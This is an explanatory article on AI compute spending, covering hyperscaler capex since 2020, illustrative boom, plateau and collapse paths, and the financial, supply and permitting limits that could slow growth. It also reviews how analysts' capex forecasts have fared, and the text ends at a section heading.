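# A plateau in AI compute spending: how it is modelled and what it would mean for AI safety

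## AI compute spending and the meaning of a plateau

AI compute spending is the money that companies put into the chips, servers, buildings and power supply used to train and run artificial intelligence. Engineers count compute, or processing power, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) or in chips of a standard type, usually Nvidia's H100. Most of the money comes from five American companies, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capital spending was about $97 billion in 2020 and is on course for about $777 billion in 2026. A plateau would be a period in which AI compute spending stays high or rises slowly, while its percentage growth falls towards that of the wider economy.

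As of December 2026, a plateau in AI compute spending is hypothetical, and spending is still growing fast. A plateau would matter because more compute has meant more capable AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, describes the growth of compute as "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress". Plans for testing AI systems, making them safe and regulating them all depend on assumptions about how fast AI will progress.

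### What the money buys

Accountants call this spending capital expenditure, or capex, which means money spent on things that last for years rather than on wages or electricity bills. Processors are the largest expense in an AI data centre, and may be Nvidia's or the cloud companies' own designs, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Servers house the processors, memory and storage, and networking equipment connects thousands of servers so they can work on one task. The rest of the money goes on land, the building and its power supply.

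The financial data firm FactSet (2026) puts processors and servers at about 60% of the five companies' capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a similar split in Alphabet's accounts, with about 65% of technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 going to servers and networking, which generally last six years, and 35% to data centres, which last seven to 40 years. A company that only wants to maintain its capacity therefore has to keep buying chips long after it has finished building data centres.

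Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because a company that pays more for the same server reports higher capex but gets no extra compute. FactSet expects spending on processors and servers to roughly double in 2026, to $380 billion, but attributes part of the rise to more expensive components, especially memory.

### Who pays and who uses it

The five big spenders are known as hyperscalers, after the size of their cloud businesses. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, usually borrow money to buy AI chips, which they then rent out.

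OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Adding such bills to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same machines twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, the rent is a running cost for Anthropic and revenue for Google, and Google's capex already includes the cost of the chips.

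Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. The leading developers together (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs smaller developers' models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds, among other things.

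Within a developer, compute has three main uses:

- **Training** is the long computation that produces a model, by adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on a huge body of data.
- **Experiments** are the trial runs, mostly smaller, in which researchers test new methods before committing to a full training run.
- **Inference** is the running of a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

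Experiments are one source of algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods so that the same ability takes less compute. If a new training method needs half the compute of the old one, the same chips can do the work of twice as many. Researchers use the term effective compute for training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

Developers divide their compute in widely different ways. Epoch AI, working partly from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, including training, and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60–40. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent about 95% of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of the same year. A developer with few customers can put nearly all its compute into new models, while one with many has to weigh research against using the same chips to earn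 revenue.

### Spending from 2020 to 2026

*Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a yearly series from the asset manager Vanguard, shows the whole rise. The growth rates below are calculated from its figures.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
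| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | +87% |

The series appears to cover the same five companies throughout. Vanguard's Qian Wang and Kevin Khang use "hyperscalers" to mean exactly those five in a market commentary published with Saleheen and Ferreira's economic outlook (2026). The series' figures for 2021 to 2025 also add up to the $1.1 trillion that S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives for the five companies over five years.

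Vanguard labels the 2026 figure "actual", but the year is not over. By Fitzgerald's count, which leaves out Oracle, the other four had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September and were telling investors to expect between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. To reach that range, they would need to spend more than $200 billion in the fourth quarter, and they spent slightly more than $200 billion in the third.

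Other analysts get different totals for the same year, mainly because they disagree about whether to count Oracle and finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company gets equipment now and pays for it over the equipment's useful life, so it spends little cash at first. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts cash spending plus new finance leases at all five companies and gets nearly $500 billion for 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* includes leases but not Oracle and gets $416 billion, which matches Vanguard's number only by coincidence. A Bloomberg tally of the same four companies, cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), comes to $359 billion.

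Part of the 87% jump in the table may come from a change in what the series includes. Vanguard's 2025 figure is well below Epoch AI's total with leases, but its 2026 figure is close to FactSet's wider estimate of close to $800 billion, which covers the calendar year and includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. FactSet's 2026 estimate for cash spending alone, across the five companies' financial years, is more than $690 billion. A growth rate of about 70% a year is safer, because Epoch AI finds it in the five companies' cash spending alone from spring 2023 to spring 2026, and its count with leases grew at the same pace.

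None of these series measures AI spending exactly. They include Amazon's warehouses and trucks, and they leave out companies that are private or outside the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct for this. Its economists subtract what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, because they think nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI, and add estimates for other companies around the world. They forecast about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The hyperscaler figure understates AI investment worldwide and overstates it in the United States, but it has the longest and clearest history.

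### Boom, plateau and collapse

In a boom, spending keeps growing by a high percentage every year. In a plateau, yearly spending holds level or grows by a shrinking percentage, with no lasting drop. In a collapse, spending falls a long way and stays down for years. Past investment cycles give some reason to take the possibility of a collapse seriously. S&P Global divides them into four phases (build, stretch, overshoot and digest), and investment is lower in the last phase.

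It takes several years of data to tell these apart. By the end of 2023, spending had grown 35%, then 21%, then fallen 3%. An observer could reasonably have announced a plateau, but spending then rose fivefold in three years.

Epoch AI points out that the stock of AI compute, meaning all the capacity installed at a given time, can keep growing for years after yearly spending levels off, because chips work for years and newer ones do more per dollar. In 2025, hyperscaler spending rose by about 70%, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled.

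AI ability depends on spending even less directly, because it also depends on how much of the chip stock developers devote to training and experiments, and on how fast their methods improve. Better algorithms could keep ability rising on a fixed stock of chips. Progress in ability could also slow while the stock is still growing, if each improvement takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

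The leading developers can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. As long as they can keep gaining share, a plateau in total spending might have little visible effect on the models they release. They were still competing for share in late 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Anthropic's compute spending as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

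### Slow growth and exponential growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage each year. Spending that starts at S and grows at a yearly rate g reaches S × (1 + g)ᵗ after t years. Growth is subexponential when the percentage falls over time. In the simplest case, spending rises by a fixed amount a each year. It reaches S + a × t after t years, and its growth rate the next year is a ÷ (S + a × t). The denominator grows while a stays the same, so the growth rate falls towards zero even though spending keeps rising. If companies added $100 billion every year to a base of $777 billion, growth would be 13% in the first year and 6% in the tenth.

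For practical purposes, steady growth of 5% a year can be treated as a plateau, although it is exponential and so strictly falls outside the definition. Over a decade, it differs little from adding a fixed amount each year. At 5% a year, $777 billion becomes about $1.27 trillion after ten years, while adding a fixed $39 billion a year, which is 5% of the starting sum, gives about $1.17 trillion. At 70% a year, the result is $157 trillion, well above annual world output, which is about $110 trillion on Goldman Sachs' figures. Spending doubles every 16 months at 70% and every 14 years at 5%. The lower rate is also not far from the growth rate of an ordinary economy. Saleheen and Ferreira expect the American economy to grow by about 2.3% in 2026, before adding inflation.

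### Three paths to 2030

In this example, all three paths start from $777 billion in 2026. On the boom path, spending grows by 70% a year, close to the recent trend. On the plateau path, it reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027, matching the analysts' consensus in Vanguard's series, and then rises by a constant amount of about $33 billion a year. On the collapse path, it also reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027, then falls by half and stays at that level.

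| Year | Boom | Plateau | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | $0.78 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.32 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.25 trillion | $1.13 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.82 trillion | $1.17 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| 2030 | $6.49 trillion | $1.20 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| Total, 2027–2030 | $13.9 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $2.75 trillion |

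These paths are illustrations that use round numbers, and real spending would be less smooth. In 2030, yearly spending on the boom path is more than five times that on the plateau path, which is only about twice that on the collapse path. In dollars, a plateau is therefore much closer to a crash than to a continued boom. But spending on the collapse path is still about a third above its 2025 level, so companies would still be buying chips on a scale that was recently a record.

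In late 2026 the data looked like a boom. Fitzgerald found that the four largest spenders spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and several had told investors to expect a further increase in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks those four will likely spend $1 trillion that year. That would be another record, but growth would be only about 37%, which is nearer to the plateau path than to the boom path. The 2027 figures may not do much to show which path spending is following, since the two differ by only a fifth that year, but in 2028 spending on the boom path is twice that on the plateau path.

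## What slows spending growth without ending it

AI spending would level off rather than collapse if companies could still afford their current spending but found it harder to increase. Several limits could have that effect: the time needed to build capacity, the cash hyperscalers' businesses bring in, the terms on which lenders will cover the rest, and shortages of power, parts and permits. Each was causing some trouble by the autumn of 2026, although spending was still rising fast.

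### Lead times

In an essay for Epoch AI that uses figures up to mid-2025, Edelman and Ho argue that growth in compute will slow because bigger projects take longer. Nobody knows how much a much larger AI system would earn, and a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. So they think investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting product reaches customers, and then decide whether to fund another. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

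How long they have to wait depends on lead time, the time between deciding to fund new capacity and having it in use. Edelman and Ho estimate it for investments of different sizes:

| What a developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
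| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One analysis concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With longer lead times, the analysis puts it around 2035.

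A simple calculation gives nearly the same delay. If a 2.2-fold increase in spending takes one year at first, and a year longer for every tenfold increase already made, then it takes 1 + x years after x tenfold increases. Reaching that point takes a total of 2.9 × (x + x²/2) years, where 2.9 is the number of years a tenfold increase takes at the original pace. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion means x = 1.8, which gives about ten years instead of five. Yearly growth falls from 120% at the start to 48% after the first tenfold increase and 32% at a trillion dollars. Lead times alone would therefore make growth subexponential without producing a plateau, since spending would still be doubling every two and a half years when it reached a trillion dollars.

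Edelman and Ho give several reasons why the delay might be smaller. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a determined government could pay for everything up front. Investors might not have to wait for a product if tests of AI systems became good at predicting the systems' economic value. Edelman and Ho also think a tenfold increase might add only four months, which in the calculation above would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to about 2032.

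The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. It would be hard to see in the first year, when the calculation implies growth of 2.0-fold instead of 2.2-fold. But Epoch AI's own tracking put the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, faster than either rate.

Spending runs ahead of finished capacity, however, and capacity has been delayed. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Nscale, a neocloud, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, against nearly 500,000 planned. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a digest of newspaper coverage, reports that Anthropic can walk away from a $45 billion contract with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is delayed.

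The assumption that investors wait for results has held up less well. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, on seven large technology companies. The companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and had taken on more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. They committed to the next round of building before they knew the returns on the last one. If demand disappoints, such contracts could sustain spending for a while, but they could also leave companies with more unwanted capacity to absorb afterwards.

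### Cash flow

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. Epoch AI found that capex was growing about 70% a year while operating cash flow was growing only about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, which is what remains after capex, would turn negative. Epoch AI presented this as a simple extrapolation, and starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the result by up to three months in either direction.

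The five companies' capex overtook their operating cash flow on schedule. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capex had not exceeded operating cash flow before in records going back to 2011, and a year earlier the companies had $143.5 billion left over. Ehsan's figures imply that operating cash flow grew by about 29%, faster than the trend, while capex doubled.

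Two companies crossed well ahead of their own trends. The table compares Epoch AI's dates with third-quarter results from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' earnings. The table leaves out Oracle, which had crossed before Epoch AI did its analysis.

| Company | Crossing date on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
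| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

One bad quarter does not establish a trend, and Alphabet's result included a $5.2 billion fine paid to the European Union and the cost of building up stocks of its TPU chips for sale. Amazon usually collects a lot of cash in the fourth quarter, but seasonality does not explain its whole decline, because its free cash flow over 12 months fell from $1.2 billion in the spring (The Next Web, 2026) to minus $42.4 billion by the end of September. For the four companies in the table, operating cash flow grew 10.4% in the third quarter while cash capex rose 108%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a Chinese investor bulletin.

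A company can keep spending more than it takes in by using savings, paying less to shareholders, selling new shares or borrowing. The five companies have already made most of the cuts they can to shareholder payouts. Ehsan found that they cut share buybacks by 83%, and that buybacks and dividends together took 9.3% of operating cash flow, the lowest proportion in at least 15 years. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities and was creating a new class of shares that it could sell.

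Investors were becoming less patient, though. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% even though its cloud revenue had doubled. When its share price is lower, a company raises less from each share it sells, so a company that keeps alarming its investors has less to spend.

Cash flow limits the growth of spending more than its level, because the companies generate new cash every year. At the rate of the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' operations generate about $720 billion a year. If they raised no outside money and paid nothing to shareholders, they could still spend nearly as much as they do now. If operating cash flow kept growing 23% a year, capex could grow at the same rate, which is far below 70% but well above a plateau.

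Some of that cash depends on the boom itself. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) recounts the Federal Reserve's description of "circular financing", in which hyperscalers and chip designers invest in smaller companies and also support their borrowing. The smaller companies can spend this money on chips and cloud services, so if they lost their funding, the hyperscalers' revenue would fall too.

S&P Global's rating analysts expect six large spenders, the five plus SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. If capex grew another 70% in 2027 and operating cash flow grew 23%, capex would exceed operating cash flow by around $370 billion.

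### Borrowing

Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

The market for AI-related debt almost closed for a short time in September 2026. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that AI-related debt issuance worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. No company sold AI-related bonds that month in the American investment-grade market, which serves borrowers that rating agencies consider relatively safe.

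Morgan Stanley called this a pause, according to the summary of its report in 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, new data centres faced problems with permits, power and politics, and higher interest rates forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. The bank expected a partial recovery in the fourth quarter. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) reports that November issuance had reached $80 billion by the 29th, more than in any other month of 2026 except June. That brought the year's total to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

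The Federal Reserve has a different total, over $680 billion by October, which includes some private sales but not others. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) warns against treating either figure as part of the other. By the Federal Reserve's count, Lichtenberg reports, debt for advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

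That share cannot rise fivefold again. Sooner or later AI borrowing has to slow towards the growth rate of the whole bond market. Many investors would force that slowdown earlier, because they limit how much they hold in any one company or industry. The portfolio managers in the Reuters report wanted better terms because there was so much new debt to absorb, though they did not expect hyperscalers to default. Some were reconsidering their limits on concentration. Heavy borrowing can also raise interest rates generally. 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh named the technology companies' bond sales as one reason for rising yields on American government debt.

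This has barely affected the strongest borrowers. 董 reports that the extra yield investors demand on hyperscalers' bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade bonds in general.

Weaker borrowers had a much harder time:

- CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, paid 7.875% interest and still had to sell its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar.
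- Yields on debt of the neocloud CoreWeave went above 15%.
- Société Générale and two large Japanese banks became more cautious about lending to data-centre projects.

At some point a project stops being worthwhile. If its owners need a 12% return and borrow at nearly 12%, they are left with almost nothing.

Tightening of this kind removes the riskiest projects first. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute and can still borrow, so total spending would slow without stopping. The Federal Reserve's data are consistent with this so far. According to 樊, the extra yield over government debt had hardly changed for investment-grade bonds since the Fed's previous report and had risen slightly for riskier bonds.

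Debt is also what would most likely turn a slowdown into a collapse. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. Hyperscalers' and chip companies' commitments include residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the loss if a building or a set of chips is worth less than expected. If many smaller companies failed together, the guarantors would have to pay when they were already short of money. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that investors may sell more in a panic because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

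### Power, parts and permits

A company with plenty of money may still be unable to connect its data centre to the grid. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Edelman and Ho. Some utility regulators now refuse to connect data centres unless they supply their own power. Nscale may have to wait until the 2030s for grid power at its British site in Loughton.

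Local opposition adds to the delay. Parekh cites figures from the Financial Times and other sources. The data firm RegLayer found at least 47 large projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure, and in a University of Pennsylvania poll over 60% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Bernstein, an investment research firm, considered only about 35% of the planned American capacity credible. These figures do not show how much compute the country has lost, because developers often announce more than they expect to build and many of the proposed restrictions may never become law.

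Chip factories are slower still to expand. Upgrading one takes about two years, partly because the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Edelman and Ho expect new factories to become necessary when compute investment reaches about $300 billion. Their figure is for a single developer, but FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers, which buy from many of the same suppliers, are together already spending about $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026.

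Memory shortages raise prices, which makes their effect on spending less obvious. Barclays analysts attribute strong business sales at server makers such as Dell more to memory costs than to companies adopting AI, according to *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026). Anyone tracking only capex could therefore mistake a shortage for a boom.

If suppliers can deliver only a fixed amount each year, compute grows by that amount and its percentage growth falls. Unmet orders carry over to the next year and keep suppliers busy even if new orders slow down. Parekh argues that local bans likewise postpone construction or move it to other states and countries.

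Physical delays can also tighten credit. Oracle told the developer of its New Mexico data centre that power supply problems temporarily excused it from its obligations. Banks had lent about $18 billion for the project, and the notice made lenders look more closely at the terms of other loans.

### Revenue

Faster growth in AI sales would ease most of these limits. The consulting firm Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and the returns investors expect. It forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Bain, another consultancy, estimates that infrastructure spending could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and that annual sales of AI services would then have to exceed $6 trillion to pay for it. The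 two estimates are hard to compare directly because Gartner adds up several years of revenue from data centres, while Bain gives the size of a whole market in one year.

Anthropic's growth is the main reason to think such forecasts may be too low. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November 2 securities filing, covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. If Anthropic's revenue only doubled each year from here, it would total about $2 trillion from 2027 to 2030, more than half of what Gartner allows for the whole industry. So either Gartner's forecast is too low or Anthropic's growth will soon slow much more.

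Gradual adoption by businesses could well slow spending growth. The Barclays analysts found that businesses spend just 5% of their technology budgets on AI. Mills reports that Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the developer Reflection AI, thinks companies may need one or two decades to reorganise their work around it.

The sales needed to sustain spending growth depend on what limits it. The five hyperscalers would need over $500 billion more operating cash flow in 2027 than in 2026 to pay for another 70% rise in capex from their own operations. That increase is nearly eight times Anthropic's current annualized revenue, and only part of any extra revenue becomes cash. A 37% rise in capex, the rate implied by Fitzgerald's forecast for the four largest spenders, would require operating cash flow to grow about 41%. Combined sales at the three largest cloud businesses grew 55.7% in the third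 quarter, according to 中财网, but much of the companies' cash comes from slower-growing businesses such as advertising and retail.

Lenders can accept less revenue in any one year because they are repaid over many years. Long contracts help reassure them. Microsoft, for example, has $677 billion of signed business that it has not yet counted as revenue. A contract is worth less to lenders if it ends before the debt is repaid. This is one of the worries about CoreWeave, which leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter periods.

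Strong sales would also shorten the wait between investments, since companies could see one generation of data centres paying off while they built the next. Strong sales would do less to ease limits on power and chip supply. A rich company can build its own power plant or outbid its rivals for chips, but a new chip factory still takes four to five years to build.

Even a plateau would require far higher AI sales than today's. Bain's figures imply about four dollars of AI sales a year for every dollar of infrastructure spending. At that ratio, spending of $1.1 trillion a year would require $4.4 trillion in annual sales. A plateau would give sales more time to reach that level, but if they stalled far short of it, companies would have reason to cut spending instead of holding it steady.

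## Spending forecasts that level off, and how such forecasts have done

Many financial analysts expect a plateau. They forecast that AI spending will grow by 25–45% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028. In the autumn of 2025, analysts expected a similar slowdown to start in 2026, but spending roughly doubled.

### Forecasts that level off

Vanguard reports the longest-range forecast, an average of analysts' estimates of hyperscaler capex. It reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

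Research teams at the banks UBS and Barclays and at Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the data company Bloomberg, expect a similar slowdown. They write mainly for paying clients, so their figures reach the public through the press. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, a partial reprint of a Reuters story from July 2026, reports UBS's figures. Two Chinese-language reports cover the others. *数据中心扩张急刹车* (赵, 2026) summarises Barclays' forecast, and *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (何, 2026) summarises Bloomberg Intelligence's.

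| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (Vanguard) | Hyperscaler capex | +87% | +42% | +9% |
| UBS, July 2026 | Hyperscaler capex | +76% | +25% | +6% |
| Barclays, October 2026 | New data-centre capacity outside China, in gigawatts | over +100% | about +35% | roughly flat |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December 2026 | Capex of hyperscalers and neoclouds | – | about +40% | high single digits |

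The consensus growth rates are calculated from totals rounded to the nearest $100 billion, so the unrounded rate for 2028 could be anywhere from zero to 19%.

UBS's forecast of $673 billion for 2026 already looks too low if it counts only the four hyperscalers named in the Reuters story (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta). Those four have since told investors to expect at least $720 billion in total. UBS's growth rates would take spending to about $890 billion in 2028, less than the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects the same companies to spend in 2027.

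Barclays measures new data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts, so rising chip prices do not inflate its figures. It expects about 25 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, over 60% of it from hyperscalers, and assumes that other developers will complete only about 40% of their planned projects. If annual additions were flat in 2028, developers would still add about 25 gigawatts that year.

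Bloomberg Intelligence cut its spending forecasts most for neoclouds, which it now expects to spend $755 billion from 2027 to 2030, down from $1.27 trillion. Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). The neocloud cut equals about 11% of what the consensus expects hyperscalers to spend over the same four years. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts blame financing and permits and see no weakening of demand, according to Prior (2026), in *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*.

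A gentler slowdown would also count as a plateau. In a June 2026 commentary on Advisor Perspectives, the asset manager AllianceBernstein expects the five hyperscalers' capex to rise from $768 billion in 2026 to nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030. Growth would average 20% a year, with the rate falling throughout.

### Forecasts that keep rising

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, follows nine cloud companies: the five hyperscalers plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026 it forecast that their capex would grow 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It had previously forecast 50% growth for that year.

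Goldman Sachs has published at least three figures for 2027, each counting something different:

- $1.2 trillion for the five American hyperscalers, as 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reports.
- $1.34 trillion for AI infrastructure worldwide, in 东方财富网's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026).
- $1.8 trillion for all AI investment worldwide, in EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

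Goldman's infrastructure forecast, from December 2026, contradicts a plateau most directly. Goldman expects spending to rise another 50% in 2028, to $2.01 trillion, as yearly additions of data-centre capacity grow from about 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028. But it considers only about 35 of those 57 gigawatts relatively low-risk. The rest depends on projects that have not broken ground. If none of those went ahead, additions would be flat in 2028, as Barclays expects.

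In August, Goldman Sachs' economists had themselves forecast something closer to a plateau, extrapolating that AI investment in the United States would rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

Prices complicate all the dollar forecasts. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory chips will take 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total capex grows 50% in 2027, as TrendForce expected, those shares imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%. The memory shares may be too high, since FactSet puts processors and servers, including their memory, at only about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026. Still, Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow 31% in a year when capex grows about 90%. Part of the difference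 comes from larger and more powerful servers, and part from higher prices.

### How earlier forecasts did

In September 2025, the consensus was that hyperscaler capex would grow 19% in 2026 and 7% in 2027. Those rates, applied to Vanguard's total for 2025, give $495 billion in 2026 and $530 billion in 2027. Vanguard now puts 2026 capex at $777 billion, and the consensus for 2027 is about twice what it was.

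TrendForce repeatedly raised its forecast of 2026 capital expenditure by cloud service providers (CSPs). It published *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* in October 2025, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* in November, and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* in February. In May, it forecast $830 billion in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*. Evertiq and Telecompaper reported the next two revisions.

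| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | $887 billion | 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

ByteDance joined the list in May, which explains part of the rise in dollars but little of the rise in growth.

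The companies also underestimated their own spending, so a forecast based on their plans would have been far too low. AllianceBernstein found that they revised their capex plans upwards by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

An earlier prediction of a slowdown came in 2022 from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about fivefold a year. CSET argued that this could not continue for long, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce and very large models caused bottlenecks in moving data between processors. It warned that the slowdown "may have already begun". Hyperscaler capex dipped in 2023, but by 2026 it was nearly five times its 2022 level. CSET was right that fivefold growth could not last forever, but it underestimated how much companies would pay to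 keep scaling.

All these misses come from the same boom, so they are not independent evidence that forecasts tend to be too low. Forecasters who assume a slowdown will be wrong every year until it arrives. If investors had lost confidence in early 2026, the same cautious forecasts could have turned out too high.

By late 2026 some forecasters, including Bloomberg Intelligence, were revising their forecasts down. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for spending on AI processors in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Its reasons included slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers, so unlike Bloomberg Intelligence it saw some weakness in demand.

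### Why the later years look flat

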